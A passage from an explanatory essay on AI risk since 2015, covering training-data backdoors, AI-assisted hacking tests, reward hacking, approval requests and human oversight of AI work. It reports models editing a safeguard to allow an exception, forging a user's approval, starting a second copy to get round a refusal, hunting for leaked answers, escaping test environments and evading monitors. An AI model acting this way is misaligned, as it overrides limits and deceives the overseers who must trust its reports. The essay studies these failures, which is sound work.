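The experiment did not demonstrate a complete attack. Companies give their models safety training after the main training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during the main training survives it. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest model was also far smaller than the best commercial ones, and more complicated behaviour may require more poisoned documents. Defenders have one advantage too, since the attacker must commit to the poisoned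 documents first and a company can then inspect both its data and its model. Still, the essay mentioned altered training data in half a sentence in 2015, and ten years later the attack looked easier to carry out than specialists had believed.

### Attacks made with AI

Dietterich and Horvitz wrote almost entirely about attacks on AI systems. They did not mention criminals using AI to attack other targets, which is odd because both had taken part in the 2008–2009 panel that foresaw malware able to learn and reason. By late 2026, attacks using AI had become a more pressing danger than attacks on AI systems.

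The clearest measurement comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which testers can safely practise attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI then had three OpenAI models try to break in without human help.

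| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the AI Security Institute, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles that the institute uses to test single hacking skills. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. Eight months later, a hardened network was compromised in every attempt.

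The test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error weakens the claim that a well-built network offers no protection. It matters less for the comparison between models, at least if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed. The lack of a security team matters more, because a real company could notice an intruder during fifteen hours of work. Chance is a smaller concern, because twelve successes in twelve attempts put the true success rate above about 78 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by the same reasoning as for the flawless tests.

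AISI considered the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model can get that rating by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Actual attacks in 2026 were cruder. On 3 November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts could see software companies finding many more flaws but had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, though *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure. The attackers were using cheap, openly available models and software originally built for security testing. They exploited no new weaknesses,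 and their tools were noisy and so easy to detect. The NCSC thought good ordinary practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks.

Most organisations, like the victims in the NCSC's warning, still face a faster and more persistent version of an old threat, which the careful engineering that Dietterich and Horvitz recommended would mostly stop. The Zero Energy network in AISI's test followed many of the best defensive practices, but the strongest models still got in. If cheap models catch up with the strongest ones, as they have tended to, ordinary good practice may soon stop being enough.

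### The rush to repair

Dietterich and Horvitz also hoped AI would help defend against cyberattacks. They expected machine learning to recognise the "fingerprints of malware", and thought the same kind of monitor that catches software errors could spot the abnormal behaviour of a program under attack.

AI has turned out to be very good at finding flaws before attackers do. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute tried using frontier models to find badly configured settings in its own research platform.

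But a flaw must still be repaired after it is found, and repairs can go wrong. In November 2026 a string of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and other companies. On 13 November a malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. Many people suspected an attack. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Hackers breached an unclassified CIA system that month in a separate incident.

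AI contributed indirectly to at least one outage. It had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. When a classified network at the National Security Agency went down on 17 November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed this patching, after which some systems did "not come back up". The agency mentioned only routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its own outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause.

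These episodes support the 2015 essay's concern with software quality, though mostly for ordinary software. They also show that its first two risks can worsen each other. Fear of attack makes people install patches quickly, and hasty patches cause errors. Waiting is also dangerous, because a published patch reveals where the flaw was. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes.

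David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises his reason, which is that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The effect of false alarms helps to explain why. An attacker's program can be wrong a thousand times with little consequence, but a defender's errors can disrupt the company it protects. A large company might log ten million events a day, and a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 of them produces 1,000 false alarms. If the detector can also act on its own, some of those alarms will shut down things that customers need.

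The hope that AI would defend against cyberattacks was therefore half right by the end of 2026. AI finds flaws faster than any human team could, but people still have to fix them without breaking anything, and automated defence is not yet reliable enough to take over. Chismon was speaking about the short term, and the balance could shift once companies have cleared their backlog of old weaknesses.

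### When the attacker is the system under test

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The security researcher Thorsten Holz recounted these incidents in *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*. For the organisations affected, this was a familiar kind of security breach. Whether the incidents also count as loss of control depends on how one defines the term. The operators could probably still have stopped the models once they noticed, but they did not notice in time to prevent the harm. Dietterich and Horvitz had listed temporary losses of control among their longer-term concerns, separately from cyberattacks.

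The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident of its own, and its response drew on the two men's near-term list. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes AISI made before resuming most of its testing in the autumn: tighter limits on internet access, a review of how it designs its tests, and real-time monitoring of the models. The monitoring resembles what the two men had proposed for cars and household robots. It suits a laboratory better than a motorway because staff can end a test, and a false alarm means little more than running the test again.

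## Literal instructions and shared control: the third and fourth risks

An attacker might make a self-driving car reckless by reducing the weight it puts on avoiding crashes, but a passenger who never mentions crashes may in effect set that weight to zero. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz imagined a passenger telling the car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" and the car driving at 125 mph. This is the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", the third of their five risks. The fourth is shared autonomy, in which people and machines hand control back and forth. These two risks are the closest the essay comes to the long-term worry, because both concern whether people can still correct a machine that is doing the wrong thing.

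### The drive to the airport

Suppose the airport is 25 miles away. The drive takes 12 minutes at 125 mph and 25 minutes at 60 mph. The crash figures in the table are invented.

| | 125 mph | 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Journey time | 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Chance of a crash | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected cost of crashing, if a crash counts as 10 million lost minutes | 1,000 minutes | 10 minutes |
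| Total | 1,012 minutes | 35 minutes |

A system that counts only journey time picks 125 mph. If it also counts a crash as 10 million lost minutes, or about 19 years, it picks 60 mph by a wide margin. The exact figure hardly matters, because the fast drive saves only 13 minutes and adds about 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a crash. The system picks 60 mph whenever it counts a crash as worse than losing three months. Almost every passenger would agree that a crash is worse, which is probably why no passenger would think to mention it.

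Adding a cost for crashes fixes only this one mistake. If the designer instead only forbids speeds above 70 mph, the car will do exactly 70 in thick fog. It may also jump red lights or block an ambulance, since its score doesn't include those either. Nobody can list every such term in advance, as Russell and his co-authors had pointed out in the priorities document that accompanied January's open letter.

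Dietterich and Horvitz wanted AI systems to reason about what people intend and to judge whether most people would consider a requested behaviour "normal" or "reasonable". They also wanted systems to recognise when to stop and "ask for directions".

Dietterich and Horvitz wrote mainly about instructions taken too literally, but the name they chose suggests a harder problem, which is stopping a system once it has started. In Goethe's 1797 poem, a sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves keep fetching water until the sorcerer comes home. The broom takes its order too literally, but the house floods because the apprentice can't stop it.

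### Superintelligence as a variation on the theme

The two men wrote that many of the scenarios about out-of-control superintelligences "are variations on this theme". Bostrom's paperclip machine is a good example. Its score counts only paperclips, just as the car's counts only minutes, and it does more damage only because it has more power.

If they were right, one research problem covers both the near and the long term. A method that lets a car work out what its passenger means would be a first step towards controlling something much more capable, and researchers could test it on cars. Companies that make cars and phone assistants would have commercial reasons to pay for the work. This is the essay's best argument for absorption. It is also hard to reconcile with the essay's ranking of near-term problems ahead of loss of control, because here the two are nearly the same problem.

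One objection comes from Bostrom's argument that a more capable system may also resist correction. Suppose the car ranks its options only by journey time and can predict what its passenger will say. If it asks whether 125 mph is acceptable, the passenger will say no and the journey will take 25 minutes. Asking adds 13 minutes, so the car ranks driving on in silence above asking. A simpler car that cannot predict the answer has no such reason to avoid the question. Asking for directions could therefore work in every test on today's cars and fail in a system that is better at predicting people, which is also the system that could do the most harm.

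If the system treats the instruction as evidence of what the passenger wants, rather than as the goal itself, it gains from asking, because the answer helps it do what the passenger wants. The essay's two remedies are therefore linked, because a capable system will reliably ask for directions only if its designers have already designed it to pursue the intention behind the words. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that systems must "always be open for feedback", but they did not explain how to build such a system.

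They also attributed all these cases to people who "failed to correctly instruct the AI system". That was a natural assumption in 2015, when researchers usually pictured a designer writing down a goal. Developers of the leading systems in 2026 reward a model for good results in training, and the model may learn to pursue something other than what it is told to do, so it can go wrong even when its instructions are clear.

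### Passing the test without doing the task

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a high reward without completing the task the reward was supposed to measure. It is common in programming, where developers reward a model when its program passes hidden tests. The model can earn the same reward by deleting the tests or finding a copy of the answer instead of solving the problem.

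Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 difficult repairs to large open-source programs, including the Linux operating system, and ran each model three times per task. Later versions of the programs already contained these repairs, but Gui removed those versions from the project's history, cut off the internet and allowed the models only to read files, so they could not find the answers. Nearly every model still searched for them, usually after starting honestly and getting stuck. Some looked first for later versions in the project's history, then for deleted material in its underlying storage, and finally through the rest of the computer. Models rarely searched for answers on the easier tasks.

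Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments where the answers had leaked. That is plausible, but the count probably includes some innocent behaviour. Gui puts searches of the computer's installed software in the most severe category, although a programmer fixing how a program uses other software might well look there. One of the 20 tasks was to correct a malformed email address, and the natural way to do that is to look the address up.

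A cleaner method is to set tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. ImpossibleBench does this by changing the tests so that they contradict the instructions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment that used ImpossibleBench on models that researchers had first trained to have a good character, some by giving them rules and others by grounding them in values. The researchers then trained the models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The character training did not prevent the models from learning to cheat.

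Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the model and the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for two Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But a zero on one benchmark doesn't mean that a company has solved the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, released in September as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports reward hacking in about 15 per cent of new tests in which the model operates a computer through its screen.

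Anthropic traced part of this to its own training. Some tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and the training had rewarded models for guessing common ones such as "admin123". In a later test with the same kind of obstacle, every Claude model Anthropic had released tried to get past the login in every run. The company concluded that about half of its computer-use training environments encouraged cheating or made it easy, and withdrew them for repair.

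Attempts were much more common than successes. On training tasks that the newest models shared, Anthropic flagged attempts to find answers outside the task in 20 to 28 per cent of episodes, with the new model at the low end. On a large group of programming tasks, the new model earned a reward by cheating in only about 0.06 per cent of episodes. The rate of rewarded cheating matters for training because a model learns from what earns a reward, but the rate of attempts gives a better idea of what these models might do if a company left a gap in its defences.

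### Misunderstanding or disregard

Dietterich and Horvitz attributed the behaviour to people leaving something out of their instructions. One way to test this is to add the missing part and see whether the behaviour stops.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source projects that had nothing to do with the challenge, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

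The drop from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent strongly supports the essay's diagnosis. OpenAI describes misbehaviour in programming tasks as a mixture of eagerness to finish and "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited", which is much the same fault as that of the car on its way to the airport.

But missing instructions don't explain everything. In another of OpenAI's tests, the models had run into an explicit barrier, such as a message denying access. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for a way around it in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 per cent. These were mostly low-stakes situations, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would have stopped many of the attempts. Still, in those runs the models had the missing information and carried on. In a simulation of ordinary office work, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes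 from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again. The user had asked for speed, and the model tried to provide it, as the car did.

Astra is more capable than Sol and behaved better on nearly all of these tests. This is encouraging because greater ability has not automatically brought more disregard for limits. But OpenAI warns that Astra more often mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

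### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or waiting

The essay did not explain how a system should decide when to ask for directions, but Horvitz had worked out a rule in 1999. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, his assistant for Microsoft's email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to arrange a meeting. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

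The rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility for the user. The example values below are invented and use Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0 |
| LookOut asks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| LookOut waits | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utilities are

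- acting: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
- asking: 0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.2*p*
- waiting: 0.4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

If LookOut could only act or wait, it should act when *p* is greater than 0.9 − 0.5*p*, which happens when *p* is above 0.6. If it can also ask, waiting is best when *p* is below about 0.43, asking from there to 0.75, and acting above 0.75. At a probability of 0.5, for example, asking is worth 0.70, waiting 0.65 and acting 0.50.

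The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. The threshold is also higher for actions that are hard to undo. If the unwanted action is deleting someone's files, and its value is −10 instead of 0, the system should act without asking only when it is more than 98 per cent sure. If interruptions annoy the user enough to lower both values for asking by more than 0.12, asking is never the best choice.

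Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they were ready for help, and found that they took longer with longer messages. If nobody answered its question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. He said he wanted it to behave like a courteous butler.

This rule answers the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem much more exactly than the essay's phrase about directions, and it would stop the car from doing 125 mph if the car had the right numbers. But the system needs a good estimate of *p*. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that language models mostly put their confidence between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not they were right. With the values in the table, such estimates would always be above the threshold of 0.75, so a model that used them would always act without asking.

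### Whether asking works

Developers now often simplify Horvitz's rule by instructing the model to get the user's approval before certain kinds of action, such as making a purchase, even when its confidence is high. OpenAI tested a similar policy in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely.

| Runs with a harmful outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
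|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all kinds | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy helped Sol much more than Astra. Horvitz's framework would predict this, because a question is worth less when the system already guesses well. The 3 per cent that remained for Astra is harder to explain this way. Some of those failures may have occurred because the model did not recognise that it needed approval, which a rule about when to ask can't fix.

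A model can also ask for permission and then disregard the reply. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra often tried to get the user's permission for certain actions (81 per cent), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some cases it had recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated. Astra also often considered that the situation might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

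In a stranger case that Anthropic found in its own offices, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion that would free computing power for an experiment. Fable 5.1 satisfied the check by quoting a message the user had never written: "Bypass limit for deletes please". In another case, one copy of the model refused to post a code review without a direct order from a person, so Fable 5.1 started a second copy and told it that the user was speaking. An automatic safeguard blocked that attempt.

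Such cases appeared in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. The company stresses that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. That is a reason to reject the idea of a scheming machine, but it doesn't answer the objection to the essay. The car that avoids asking its passenger has no goal of its own either; it only gives its assigned task more weight than the passenger's consent.

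None of these models tried to stop anyone from switching it off, so they are weak evidence for the strongest form of the long-term worry. But they do show that requests for approval can fail for the reason the objection gives, even in systems much less capable than a superintelligence. The deletion fraud succeeded because the safety check accepted the model's account of what the user had said. Engineers can fix this with ordinary security work, by requiring approval through a channel the model cannot write to. That also reduces how much people need to trust the model.

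### When the autopilot lets go

Dietterich and Horvitz introduced shared autonomy with an example of its benefits. In the online game Foldit, people and computers together had worked out in three weeks a structure that neither could find alone. It was the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus that causes a disease similar to AIDS, although Dietterich and Horvitz described it as the structure of the virus that causes AIDS. Foldit's players could take their time, but the two were more worried about tasks in which control has to pass quickly between person and computer. They mentioned airline accidents in which pilots had misunderstood the situation when they took over from an autopilot.

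The crash of Air France flight 447 is the best-known example. On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. Without reliable readings the autopilot switched off, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The standard response was to hold a set pitch and engine power until the readings returned, which they did within about a minute.

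Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died. France's accident investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew never understood they were in a stall and so never tried to recover.

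The aircraft's design made this harder to understand. Below a certain measured speed, the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to cause the problem.

Research on pilots fits this account. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study which found that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their awareness of the situation and ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A pilot who has spent hours watching an autopilot can still fly the aircraft but may not know what it is doing, which a pilot needs to know in a sudden handover.

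Dietterich and Horvitz hoped that AI would help by "anticipating when human control will be required" and giving people the information they need. This should work well for handovers that a machine can predict. At 60 mph, a car whose mapped route ends in two miles can give the driver two minutes' warning. It works less well when the machine hands over control because something has failed. These handovers are often the hardest, and the machine may have little information to provide. Flight 447's autopilot disconnected when it lost its airspeed readings, so it could neither warn the pilots in advance nor show them how fast they were flying.

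Automation has nevertheless made flying much safer, and a system that hands over control badly may still be better than leaving everything to tired people. The essay's narrower point, that a person who is officially in charge isn't necessarily able to take over, has held up well.

### More work than anyone can read

By 2026, approving an AI agent's work had replaced taking over a vehicle as the most common handover. The agent writes a program or runs an experiment, and the person who approves the result has more than a few seconds but far too much to read.

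Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured this in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Over the same period, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of its 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes.

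The amount of code nearly tripled while comments per line fell by a little over half, so the total number of comments probably rose slightly. Reviewers seem to have spread about the same effort over much more code, rather than become lazier. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline in comments per line only suggestive. About 80 per cent of changes without signs of AI use still received a formal human review, but the share was below 30 per cent for accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes in a quarter.

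People inside the leading companies describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". According to Anthropic's own figures for August 2026, its model led 26 per cent of its research and development work, meaning it did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can supervise and approve work without understanding it, a problem related to Horvitz's 2026 warning about understanding AI.

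Checking everything an AI system produces is unrealistic. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was strong or weak and concentrate on borderline cases. The study consisted of four design workshops, so it is better evidence of how people experience oversight than of how many errors they catch.

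Faas and colleagues also use a definition of effective oversight that helps connect these cases. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own state (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The pilots of flight 447 had the power to intervene but not the knowledge. A programmer who approves code unread is in the same position, and may lack the motivation too.

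Margondai and colleagues conclude from the experimental record that simply combining a person with an AI system often produces worse results than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments in the largest review used simple systems that predate today's language models, so the finding may not apply fully to current systems.

People may also get worse at a task they have handed over. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study in which experienced doctors began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors later worked without it, the share of procedures in which they found a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Critics pointed out that the study covered only nineteen doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the result. Bodkin and colleagues cite stronger evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which found that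 people who used AI to learn a new programming tool understood it less well.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a direct test. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research at a leading AI company and question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a doctoral student, without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. The auditors would need to examine only a random sample of the work. By the same arithmetic as for software tests, 17 audits are enough to find at least one failure with 99 per cent confidence if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 are enough if only a twentieth would.

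Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading company, and competition gives companies a reason to make them easy to pass. The audits would also slow research, which is partly the intention. Their main advantage over an approval button is that they test whether a person understands the work.

Dietterich and Horvitz's own remedy was for AI to give people the critical information they need. Companies now do something closer to this when they use a second model as a monitor. The monitor makes far better use of a reviewer's time than reading at random, but it relies partly on the written reasoning of the model it checks. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to include incriminating details in its reasoning, and better at controlling what that reasoning contained. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

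## From essay to research programmes and institutions, 2015–2018

Dietterich and Horvitz did much of what they asked others to do. Dietterich won a grant to study how AI systems should behave when they encounter something unforeseen, and made that the theme of his presidential address to AAAI. Horvitz helped large technology companies set up a joint body on good practice and testified about AI before the US Senate. Long-term risks from AI took up very little of this work, sometimes a single sentence, although the donors behind Dietterich's grant took them seriously.

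### The grants from Musk's gift

On 1 July 2015, three months before the October essay, FLI announced its first awards from Musk's $10 million gift. It had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, contributed $1,186,000, and Musk's gift covered the rest. FLI kept $4 million for whichever areas later looked most promising. The average project got about $190,000, roughly enough to fund one doctoral student for three years.

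FLI credited January's open letter with persuading Musk to donate. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he had said at the time. If the letter did persuade him, Dietterich and Horvitz helped raise money for research on loss of control just by signing it. But Musk had been warning about AI since the previous summer, so he might have donated anyway.

FLI's announcement doesn't divide the money between near-term and long-term questions, and any division would be rough. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported that the largest award was $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total. This is almost certainly the £1 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre, which the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) linked to the "long-term prospect" of machines smarter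 than people. A project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the values of superintelligent systems was also plainly long-term. So was the $49,310 grant that paid for part of one researcher's time at AI Impacts, a small group that studies when advanced AI might arrive (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

Other teams studied the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and machines that explain their decisions. Three more teams worked on systems that learn what people want by watching them, an approach that could be useful for both household robots and a superintelligence. Long-term questions therefore got at least a fifth of the money, and much more if those three projects count as long-term.

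Several recipients were leading figures in the field, including Dietterich; Manuela Veloso, a past president of AAAI; and Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI. Their reputations probably did as much as the money to make the subject respectable. Dietterich had signed the letter that FLI credited with inspiring the gift and then received some of the money, though such overlap would have been hard to avoid in such a small field.

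His own award of $200,000 funded a project called "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation" (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*). He wanted to build systems that detect when a situation is unlike anything they have learned from, then act cautiously and ask people for help.

### Dietterich's presidential address

Dietterich developed the same idea in his presidential address on 14 February 2016, at AAAI's conference in Phoenix. AAAI's magazine later published it as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017). He began with uses of AI in which a mistake could kill people or do enormous damage, such as surgery, the power grid and autonomous weapons. Such systems would have to withstand five kinds of problems: operators' mistakes, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, errors in the system's model of the world, and things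 the model leaves out.

The first three are close to risks in the October essay, and Dietterich again used the example of the passenger in a hurry to reach the airport. He devoted the rest of the address to the last two, which he discussed as *known unknowns* and *unknown unknowns*. A known unknown is something the system represents as uncertain, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain. An unknown unknown is missing from the system's model. Dietterich used an old example from AI research, in which an engineer can list many conditions for a car to start, including fuel and a charged battery, but will not think to add that there must be no potato in the tailpipe.

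Putting everything into the model would not help either. By Dietterich's rule of thumb, a learned model's error rate is proportional to its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so a model twice as complex needs twice the data to be as accurate. He listed eight ways to cope.

| | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | Robust optimisation | Pick the plan that does best against an imaginary adversary who can alter the problem's numbers, within a budget |
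| | Regularisation | Penalise complicated models, which tend to memorise their training examples |
| | Risk-sensitive objectives | Judge a plan by its bad outcomes, not only its average |
| | Robust inference | Prefer conclusions that survive changes in the probabilities or further evidence |
| Unknown unknowns | Detecting model failures | Raise an alarm when an input is unlike the training data |
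| | Causal models | Learn what causes what, because causes carry over to new settings better than correlations |
| | Portfolios | Combine different methods, so that one can succeed where another fails |
| | Expanding the model | Add knowledge, and keep testing for the errors that come with it |

SATzilla, a program for hard logic problems, illustrates the case for portfolios. It briefly analyses each problem, then picks one of seven solvers. On one set of 1,490 problems, with a limit of twenty minutes per problem, SATzilla solved 92 per cent, while the best single solver solved 80 per cent.

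### Judging a policy by its worst outcomes

A policy is a rule that tells a system what to do in each situation. Planning programs usually look for the policy with the best average result. Dietterich objected that a conservation policy can have a good average even if the species dies out a quarter of the time. Among the risk-sensitive alternatives, he recommended *conditional value at risk*, which judges a policy by the average of its worst outcomes. If *V* is the policy's total reward and *q* is the level that *V* falls below with probability *α*, then

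CVaR = the average of *V* over the cases where *V* ≤ *q*.

With *α* at 10 per cent, only the worst tenth of the outcomes counts. Here are two invented policies.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all outcomes | 10 | 8 |
| Average of the worst tenth | −20 | 2 |
| Average of the other nine-tenths | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Overall average if the bad outcomes really happen 17.5% of the time | 7.5 | 7.5 |

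A has the higher ordinary average, but B does better on conditional value at risk. A cautious person might accept B's lower average to avoid the −20. The last row shows a reason to choose B that doesn't depend on being cautious. If the system's model puts the chance of a bad outcome at 10 per cent but the true figure is above 17.5, B is better even on average.

In 2015 Yinlam Chow and his colleagues proved more generally that the policy with the best conditional value at risk also does best against an adversary who can make any course of events up to 1/*α* times as likely. "Acting conservatively confers robustness!" Dietterich wrote. When *α* is 10 per cent, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to ten, which is enough to make A's worst tenth certain. A is then worth −20 and B is worth 2.

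In his illustration, a policy chosen this way raised the average of the worst tenth of outcomes from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up many of the best results. Conditional value at risk also protects only against known unknowns, because an event left out of the model has a probability of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by ten.

### Noticing what is new

Dietterich's group had trained a program to sort photographs of stream insects into 54 kinds, for scientists who monitor the health of rivers. Real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, which the program had to assign to one of the 54 kinds. When the group let the program decline to answer if its confidence was low, it rejected about 20 per cent of the familiar insects and still accepted about 20 per cent of the new objects.

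A separate anomaly detector, which scores how unusual each input is, did somewhat better in a test on letters of the alphabet. But to miss fewer than 5 per cent of the unfamiliar letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones.

More training can make the problem worse. Kumar reports that as the team gave one standard method more examples of familiar categories, it became more confident that new objects belonged to those categories.

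By 2018 the team had a way to set the alarm with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers can't label examples of things nobody has thought of, so the method uses an unlabelled sample from the real world and an estimate of how much of it is new. Suppose 100 objects in a sample of 1,000 are new. Tests on labelled data show that 20 per cent of familiar objects set off the alarm at a given setting, so about 180 of the 900 familiar objects in the sample should set it off. If the alarm goes off 270 times, about 90 of those alarms come from new objects, which means it is catching about 90 per cent of them. Engineers can then make the alarm more sensitive until it catches 99 per cent. If they overestimate the share of new objects, the alarm will be more sensitive than it needs to be, but it will still catch enough of them.

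The guarantee covers missed objects but not false alarms, so a poor detector can meet it by flagging nearly everything. It also requires a sample that resembles the conditions of use. Still, the work made real progress on one of the hardest requests in the October essay, and a charity concerned with the long term had helped pay for it.

### Robustness without superintelligence

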